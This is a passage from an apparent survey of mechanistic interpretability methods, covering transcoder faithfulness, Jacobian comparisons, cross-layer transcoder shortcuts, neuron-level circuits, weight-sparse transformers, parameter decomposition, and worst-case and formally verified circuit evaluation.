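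The published diagram does not explain why attention heads carried the digits to the equals sign. The researchers deliberately left out latents that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those for "this is a maths problem", and did not measure whether the remaining parts suffice. The labels can also be wrong. From examples in ordinary text, the researchers first interpreted a lookup latent for 6 and 9 as "the sum ends in 5". They were able to correct this by running all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but a latent about, say, harmful requests can't be tested exhaustively.

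Graphs also show only active latents. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found "can't answer" latents that the model switches off when it recognises a name. An ordinary graph of a confident answer would not include them.

### Perturbing the original model

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. The edge between two latents is a fixed weight, and the experiments freeze the attention patterns, so suppressing the first latent is almost certain to lower the second by roughly the predicted amount. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the effects on a third latent and on the output also match the predictions. They also typically chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to set latents to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little.

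They therefore ran two broader checks. On 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. This probably overstates the graphs' accuracy somewhat, since it seems to include pairs whose agreement is nearly guaranteed.

The other check compared the effects of making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew over later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. Larger cross-layer transcoders matched the original model's outputs better but did slightly worse on this check, so predicting outputs better did not make the mechanism more faithful.

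### A substitute that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the right mechanism is known. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most inputs are random lists in which many of the numbers are zero. A transcoder trained on them finds the right latents. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear 5% of the time. The transcoder now learned an additional latent that recognises p and writes out the whole answer:

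y gains p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original network does not treat the repeated input p differently from other inputs. The transcoder memorises p because the sparsity penalty is lower with one active latent than with three. Latents that memorise p appeared when the product of the repetition rate and the weight of the sparsity penalty was high enough. The three ordinary latents also changed so that they stay off when p appears.

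A hand-built example shows the consequences. The input is three non-negative numbers, and the correct output equals the input. The replacement model has four latents. One is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds 1 to all three outputs per unit of activity. The other three, one for each input, have the form ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and each writes to the corresponding output.

| Input | Correct output | Substitute's output |
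|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the training data contained only inputs like the first two, the substitute's error would be zero. In the third row, the substitute differs from the original because lowering the first number also lowers its other two outputs. This dependence appears in the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. At p, the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the substitute's has 1s everywhere.

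Olah's remedy was to add the mismatch between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing them in full would be very expensive, so he compared their effects on random vectors v:

average over v of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

This removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three individual numbers remained slightly off. A transcoder can partly get around the method by adding barely active latents with large weights, which change the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Olah also does not think a perfect Jacobian match would be desirable in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains nine small terms unrelated to it. He describes the whole note as very preliminary.

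### What agreement can establish

Matching the original model on the training data does not show that a replacement uses the same mechanism, because many computations can produce the same outputs on those inputs. Perturbations rule out only the computations that respond to them differently from the original. In the table, for example, the wrong replacement would still match the original if the first number rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and the others stayed at zero.

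*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that its replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that poor decomposition can't explain why it found no circuit of a certain kind there. The match makes gross errors unlikely, but a replacement model that reached the same tokens by another route could still hide such a circuit. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) found that intervening on latents and paths picked out by a cross-layer transcoder affected the output much more than intervening on random ones. This is evidence that those latents and paths matter, but it doesn't show that the graph has their order or their roles right.

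Training a separate transcoder for each layer limits how far the replacement model can depart from the original model's mechanism. Each transcoder must predict the original's activity after a single step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that agreed on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) weakens this constraint because a latent in an early layer can directly write the result of a later step.

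*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The four first-layer neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), test the two XORs. The second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is on only if both XORs are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced every activation perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its eight active first-layer latents formed a lookup table that wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Per-layer transcoders recovered the two steps.

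The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of all of a latent's output vectors concatenated, so one latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a length of 2, while four separate latents that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 4.

In a discussion of the online version of the paper, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1. The hand-built network allows such a test. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the second layer switches on although c and d are equal, while a lookup latent such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) stays off. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication could agree on every input and still be different mechanisms. That difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a model reasons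 in steps or recalls an answer, even when the predictions are the same.

The evidence from trained language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two tools also gave conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B continues a memorised passage of the MIT software licence ("publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell"). The CLT's graph looked like pure memorisation, but the per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 other texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering these latents changed "sell" to "selling", but the researchers found no counterpart to them in the CLT. They acknowledge that the CLT could still be right and that the intermediate step could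 be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. As a remedy, they favour penalising each layer's output vector separately. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how activity spread across layers.

### Jacobians of trained transcoders

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied the Jacobian comparison to published per-layer transcoders. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP block's. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that closely copy a single neuron, which scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05.

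The result suggests that the remaining latents contribute little to how the block responds to small changes. But an MLP block's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, which favours latents that copy neurons. Olah's point about superposition is also a reason not to expect a score near 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only these rates of change, not larger interventions. In a preliminary look at two CLTs, they found that latents that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is consistent with the worry about skipped steps but does not confirm it.

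### Putting attention back

Freezing attention patterns can remove the step that needs explaining. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before the model turns them into weights, a head's attention scores are products of a query and a key. If the stream at each of the two positions is a sum of latents, the score splits into one term per pair:

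score = sum over i, j of (activity of i at the query) × (activity of j at the key) × (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the latents' directions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers also record how much each head contributes to each edge. In the "Sally" example, part of the score came from latents for the names of aunts and uncles. Removing these latents from the key side of 3% to 10% of heads made the model name generic aunts instead. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, removing the latents from less than half as many heads was enough, which they attribute to self-repair.

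This method explains individual attention scores, but how much a head attends to one position also depends on the scores of the others, and researchers still have to look by hand for why a head did not attend elsewhere. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits scores into readable components and measures how much of each score those components leave unexplained.

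The number of possible paths through attention heads between two transcoder latents grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE at every layer of the residual stream. They also tried transcoder-like replacements for attention layers, but the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. With SAEs, however, influence must again pass through the real MLP blocks, so the edges are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

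## Neurons, sparse weights and parameter components as units

SAEs and transcoders are separately trained approximations, so a circuit built from them may partly describe the approximation instead of the network. To avoid this, researchers have gone back to using neurons as units, trained networks with far fewer connections, and split the weights into components. Comparing these units with learned dictionaries requires a standard for judging which units are better.

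The usual standards for a part are that people can interpret it, that circuits made of such parts are small, and that changing it changes the output. A part can meet all three without explaining how the model computes its answer. On IOI, for example, one direction in the final residual stream raises the score of "Mary" and lowers that of "John". This direction is easy to label, it forms a one-node circuit, and patching it switches the answer, but it only contains the result of the computation. Olah's memorising latent also gave a very short but wrong explanation.

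A stricter standard requires the parts to be ones that training produced and that the network computes with separately. Neurons have an advantage here because the nonlinearity acts on each one individually, but this doesn't guarantee that each neuron has its own meaning.

### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than SAE latents partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP block's output instead of the neurons' activations. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream and have no special meaning individually. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares neuron activations with output coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and not "do". Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

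The researchers scored each part on 300 prompt pairs, kept the highest-scoring parts and replaced the rest with their means. They tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. They measured faithfulness in the usual way but defined "completeness" differently from Wang and colleagues, as the share of performance that remains when the circuit itself is ablated, so the best score is 0.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP, which runs the model normally but treats its nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when computing gradients, closed the gap with the SAEs trained on MLP blocks. For example, take the function SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Changing x from 0 to −1 changes SiLU(x) by −0.27. The ordinary gradient at x = −1 is 0.07, which gives an estimate of −0.07. RelP holds σ(x) at its value there,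 0.27, and gets exactly the right change, −0.27. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while the researchers used ten for integrated gradients.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. This count includes a neuron once for each token position where it appears in the circuit, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. The setup of the comparison also favored the SAEs, because an SAE circuit could include the reconstruction error as a node, while neurons leave no such error.

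However, the nodes in this test are MLP neurons, so the attention heads presumably kept running. If so, the result is for 200 neurons plus all of attention, much as the IOI result was for 26 heads plus all the MLP blocks. Subject–verb agreement also depends on one simple property, whether a noun is singular or plural. The researchers' other task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, needs an intermediate step. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons.

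### Whether a neuron has one job

A small circuit of neurons is easier to study if each neuron has one job, but most researchers have doubted since 2020 that neurons work this way. Nick Cammarata helped raise that doubt as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the source of the neuron that responds to cats and cars. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, thinks the doubt was largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks are readable and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous exceptions.

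He prefers an explanation he calls "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs as it develops during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that it combined unrelated things, although each step was a natural extension of the last.

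If superposition is the right explanation, a network short of neurons should store unrelated features together, whereas under recursive generalisation its neurons should cover broader concepts. Cammarata trained image classifiers over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in smaller networks did cover broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for all cars, while a large one had neurons for particular kinds of car. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable in the new version.

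Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V-shaped contours. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V-shaped contours" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it predicts responses to other objects, though it doesn't obviously cover the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also reported.

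For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It counts "neuron poles", because a neuron in a modern MLP block can be strongly active in two directions. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

where h is the residual stream and g and u are lists of weights. The neuron adds a times a fixed vector to the stream. Since a can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the stream either way along that vector, and each sign is one pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

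He warns that these shares depend on the choice of thresholds. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its role is broader if weak activations are counted. Some activations that seemed unrelated turned out to predict "boat" as the next word. The analysis tool had missed this because it used only the earlier text.

The audit is also hard to compare with older results. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, points out that this figure and the 90% figure are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison from the same model, where Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling is about four percentage points,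 but the two studies still used different tests of interpretability.

### What a readable neuron leaves open

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote several of the patching studies, was less impressed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

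The number of meanings a neuron appears to have depends heavily on the standard for separating them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to break a neuron's activity into separate conditions and group similar ones. It treats "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage", for example, as two meanings of one neuron. Without its refinement step, the method found about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Cammarata might describe some of those neurons as having one job with offshoots. He says the exact count matters little and the important question is why two things share a neuron.

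One can also judge a neuron by what it adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of when it was active didn't mention John, but it promotes the same word each time. Whether the neuron has one meaning depends on whether "John" counts as a concept or as a word that two concepts share.

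In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because the John neuron has more than one and still passes this test. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that are each interpretable.

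Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that detects pointed objects could combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. A description based on each neuron's usual activity might be accurate and still omit that combination.

Goodfire's technical follow-up answers some of this criticism. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and classified neurons by their role in circuits rather than by whether the texts that activate them seem related. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. They concede that some neurons are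 genuinely polysemantic.

They also tested whether weak activations can be ignored. On each run, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's "mixture of experts" blocks (MLP blocks in which only some parts run for each token). The loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, it would have risen to about 2.06, which typically gives the right next token about 6% less probability. The test chose different activations on each run, so it doesn't show that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. An average loss could also hide damage to a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations, the kind of case Nanda worries about.

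A good description should also predict when a neuron will be active. Given only a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even a rough label such as "Colorado" would rule out most random text. In a harder test, the model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the ablation damage that such a replacement could repair at best. This result applies to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range, and their descriptions are less precise between these extremes.

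Even if every neuron had one meaning, superposition could still occur in the residual stream. An MLP block has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions can't all be at right angles and must interfere to some extent. According to Nanda's glossary, quoted in the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, because a network may have no more features than neurons but represent them along directions that don't align with individual neurons. Counting neurons with one meaning is therefore not enough to determine whether superposition occurs.

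A network may also have readable features that no single neuron represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to InceptionV1's early layers and found curve detectors for angles that the known neurons didn't cover. Overcrowding in the late layers, which Cammarata blames for much of the network's messiness, doesn't obviously explain this result.

Using neurons as units requires no additional training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. This supports trying neurons first.

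### Training a network with few connections

Another option is to train a network whose parts are easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts or combine many inputs.

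They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was non-zero wherever they applied the limit.

To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that did the task well enough:

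1. Treat every neuron, attention channel, and reading or writing of one residual stream coordinate as a node, and every non-zero weight as an edge.
2. Give each node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, keep the node. Otherwise, fix the node at its mean activation over the training data.
3. Adjust the numbers to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes. A node is either in or out, which gives no useful gradient, so use the gradient of a smooth curve as a substitute.
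4. Select the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

At the same task loss, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model (one with no limit on its weights) that predicted its training data equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

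The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block is positive on both single and double opening quotes. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the right closing quote. The circuit's main parts have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them, so those parts may have other functions on other text. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes they interpreted kept exactly the same meaning across the training data.

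Mean ablation doesn't test whether the labels on the nodes are right, because the nodes inside the circuit run as usual regardless of their labels. Causal scrubbing would be a stricter test of the labels. Gao and colleagues checked their labels by hand with activation patching, on three tasks they chose for their apparent simplicity.

Their best evidence about mechanism comes from a prediction. In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far. A later head then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If each mark is 1, the averages look like this:

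| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

The long nested list and the flat list give the same average, so the model should close long nested lists wrongly. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model made this mistake. An explanation that only matched the original prompts would have given them no reason to look for it. Dense models of similar ability made the mistake too, which suggests, but doesn't show, that they also use an average.

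For a fixed number of parameters, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that they will ever match the best dense models.

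Studying a sparse model also explains only that model unless researchers can connect it to the model they care about. Gao and colleagues report early results with "bridges", small trained maps that convert a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back before every attention and MLP block. During training, they run computations that switch from one model to the other partway through, and penalise any difference from the dense model's output. The sparse model then becomes a replacement model, which raises the same doubts about mechanistic faithfulness as a set of per-layer transcoders does.

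### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a trained network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The aim is for each component to be simple and for the network to need only a few of them on any given input. "Simple" usually means low rank, so that a component reads from and writes to only a few directions.

The earlier example with three features and two numbers shows the idea. Its weight matrix has one column per feature:

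W = [1, −0.5, −0.5; 0, 0.87, −0.87]

The semicolon separates the two rows. W is the sum of three matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and sets the others to zero. If only feature A is present, removing the second and third matrices doesn't change the result. Splitting W into its two rows instead would give fewer components, but features B and C would each need both. The column split is better if each input should need as few components as possible, and it recovers the three features even though neither of the stored numbers corresponds to one.

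Researchers developed two versions of the method in 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input, keeps the most important ones and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including the toy model of superposition. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq et al., Goodfire, June 2025) introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which instead learns to predict which components an input needs, then removes random amounts of the others and checks that the output stays the same. These changes made the method less sensitive to its settings and let it handle somewhat larger toy networks, though these were still far smaller than a language model.

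Because the components add up to the real weights, this approach doesn't leave an unexplained remainder as a transcoder does. But useless splits also add up to the real weights, so the choice between splits depends on the other two conditions. Results on toy networks show that these conditions can select the right split when the mechanisms are simple and known. A language model might have several splits that satisfy both conditions about equally well.

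The best unit may also differ between parts of a transformer. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects no single tool to be best for everything, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLP blocks fairly sparse and tractable already, and expects parameter decomposition to be useful mainly for attention, which has no neurons to start from.

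## From tested parts to claims about the whole network

Researchers test a network's parts on particular prompts, but they usually want to know how the network behaves in general. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. The test inputs represent the inputs that matter.
2. The parts keep their roles on other inputs.
3. The parts' effects combine as the explanation describes.
4. Whatever the explanation leaves out is unimportant.

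One premise can be true while another is false. For example, a circuit might match the model on every relevant prompt even though the researcher has misunderstood how the circuit's parts combine.

### Worst cases among ordinary prompts

Miller and colleagues recommend reporting a circuit's worst case as well as its average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions and the circuit's. The table gives results for a million prompt pairs per task, paired as in the original studies.

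| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

Assuming natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit typically gives the model's likely tokens about 55% as much probability as the model does. At 8.83, it typically gives them about 1/7,000 as much.

The Greater-Than circuit performed well, and its top answers were valid years even in the ten worst cases listed. The IOI circuit sometimes failed at the task itself. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's top answer was "Stephen", but the circuit scored "Jacob" much higher.

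In their main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let any corrupted prompt pair with any clean one, so the place and the object could differ too. The IOI circuit's average divergence then rose to 5.15 and its worst to 14.64. They consider this fair because the published explanation doesn't depend on the place or the object. But in eight of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer was "them", a natural ending for the corrupted prompts, where a third person gives something after two others have gone somewhere. Wang and colleagues proposed the circuit to explain how the model chooses between two names, not why it produces a name at all, so these failures fall partly outside their claim.

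Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some parts outside the circuit are inactive until a romantic object appears. This can't be the whole explanation, because the object was a basketball in four of the ten worst cases in the main experiment.

Random sampling can show how common large errors are. By one calculation, 1,049 independent pairs are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the error with 95% confidence. But random sampling can't put a bound on the error for the worst input.

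### Guarantees over a continuous range

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses proofs instead of samples to check circuits. Suppose a network computes 2x + ReLU(x − 0.9), and the proposed circuit keeps only 2x. The two agree at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so testing only those inputs would suggest a perfect match. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the largest difference is 0.1, and one can prove this without trying every x.

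Write f_G for the network, f_C for the circuit, α for the activations inserted outside the circuit, and δ for the largest difference allowed. There are two guarantees:

input robustness: |f_C(z, α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a range, with α fixed

patching robustness: |f_C(x, α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that inputs in a range can produce, with the input x fixed

To find a circuit with such a guarantee, Hadad and colleagues proceed as follows:

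1. Join the full network and a copy of the candidate circuit into one larger network that outputs both results.
2. Give this network to a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on what a network can output, and ask whether the two results can ever differ by more than δ.
3. Start with every part in the circuit and try removing them one at a time. Accept a removal only if the verifier proves that the guarantee still holds.

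They tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01 and the score for the right digit to differ by up to 2 logits. Circuits found by checking only sample images had 12.6 neurons on average, but only 19% of them stayed within the 2-logit limit over the whole range of pixel changes. The certified circuits had 15.8 neurons and all stayed within the limit, but finding each one took about ten minutes instead of a fraction of a second. When pixels could change by up to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, which hardly simplified the network.

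The other networks were also small image models, in which the parts were 8, 48 or 72 convolutional filters (sets of weights that a network applies across an image). Each circuit's guarantee covered only three images and slight variations of them. It's also unclear what range of inputs would be useful for a language model. The range could include small changes to a prompt's embeddings, but most of the resulting embeddings would correspond to no text, and a paraphrase of the prompt might lie far outside the range.

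### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Since no test covers every input, researchers have to assume that a part still does the job they have described on inputs they haven't tested. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption in small transformers trained to close brackets. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head in the second layer finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which determines the right closing bracket.

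The researchers simplified this head's queries and keys, for example by keeping only the few directions that captured most of their variation. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The simplified vectors seem to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which distinguishes depth 1 from depth 2 but not depth 2 from depth 4.

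Another simplification made the head put all its attention on the bracket with the highest score. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, this version was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. A researcher who relied on it would have made the opposite error and overestimated how well the original handled these sequences.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying a head changed more of the model's predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it did not change more of them on more deeply nested Java. The effect was largest for a head that seems to be an induction head. With that head simplified, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, but only 61% in the language with the largest drop.

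On unfamiliar inputs, the bracket head still seems to find the unmatched bracket, but the simplified account of how it does so fails. These results don't show that the heads' functions change on such inputs. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Explanations can also pass this kind of test. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that their model would close long nested lists wrongly.

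### Removing transistors from a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied a standard method of neuroscience to a system that people already understand. They disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of several video games. Disabling the transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases, stopped every game in 1,560, and stopped just one game in some of the others. They call this last finding "grossly misleading" as evidence of a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any one game.

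Suppose removing a transistor makes an adder give the wrong answer only when both digits and the carried digit are 1. If Donkey Kong is the only game that computes this sum while starting up, only Donkey Kong will fail. The experiment has correctly found a part that the game needs, but which games fail depends on which sums each one uses.

Similarly, in a language model, a head that copies names in general will look specific to IOI if none of the other tasks in the test involves names. Even a large specificity gap, like the ones Li and Subramani measured for neurons, depends on which tasks the researchers chose to compare.

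The analogy is weak in other ways. A chip's games are software, separate from its transistors, so no transistor could have been dedicated to Donkey Kong. A neural network's weights contain both its general machinery and whatever it has learned about particular tasks, so it can have task-specific parts. Li and Subramani found some for addition. Interpretability researchers also have better tests, such as interchange interventions, than removing one part and seeing whether the system fails.

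In both chips and networks, removing parts one at a time can't show how they combine. Interaction effects such as self-repair can make important parts look unimportant. Interactions can also make unimportant parts look necessary, as in a circuit from Hadad and colleagues that computes x₂ XOR x₁ XOR x₁, with a separate part for each term. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing either copy makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves it right. A researcher who removed only single parts would conclude that both copies are necessary, although together they have no effect on the output.

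Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this mistake under certain conditions, one of which is that any activations different parts can have separately can also occur together. Grant and colleagues' theorem about swapped coordinates is a reason to doubt that trained networks meet this condition.

### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps researchers choose where to change it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and located each one by causal tracing, which adds noise to a sentence's subject and then restores clean activations. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time and measured how far the model adopted it.

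At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly less well on facts for which tracing found a larger effect there (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

This is partly because ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was above 96% at all layers but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing still explained at most about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer alone.

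They still accept that causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but they think editing depends on where a change would best override that information. This is plausible because all layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit to one layer could outweigh what several others contribute.

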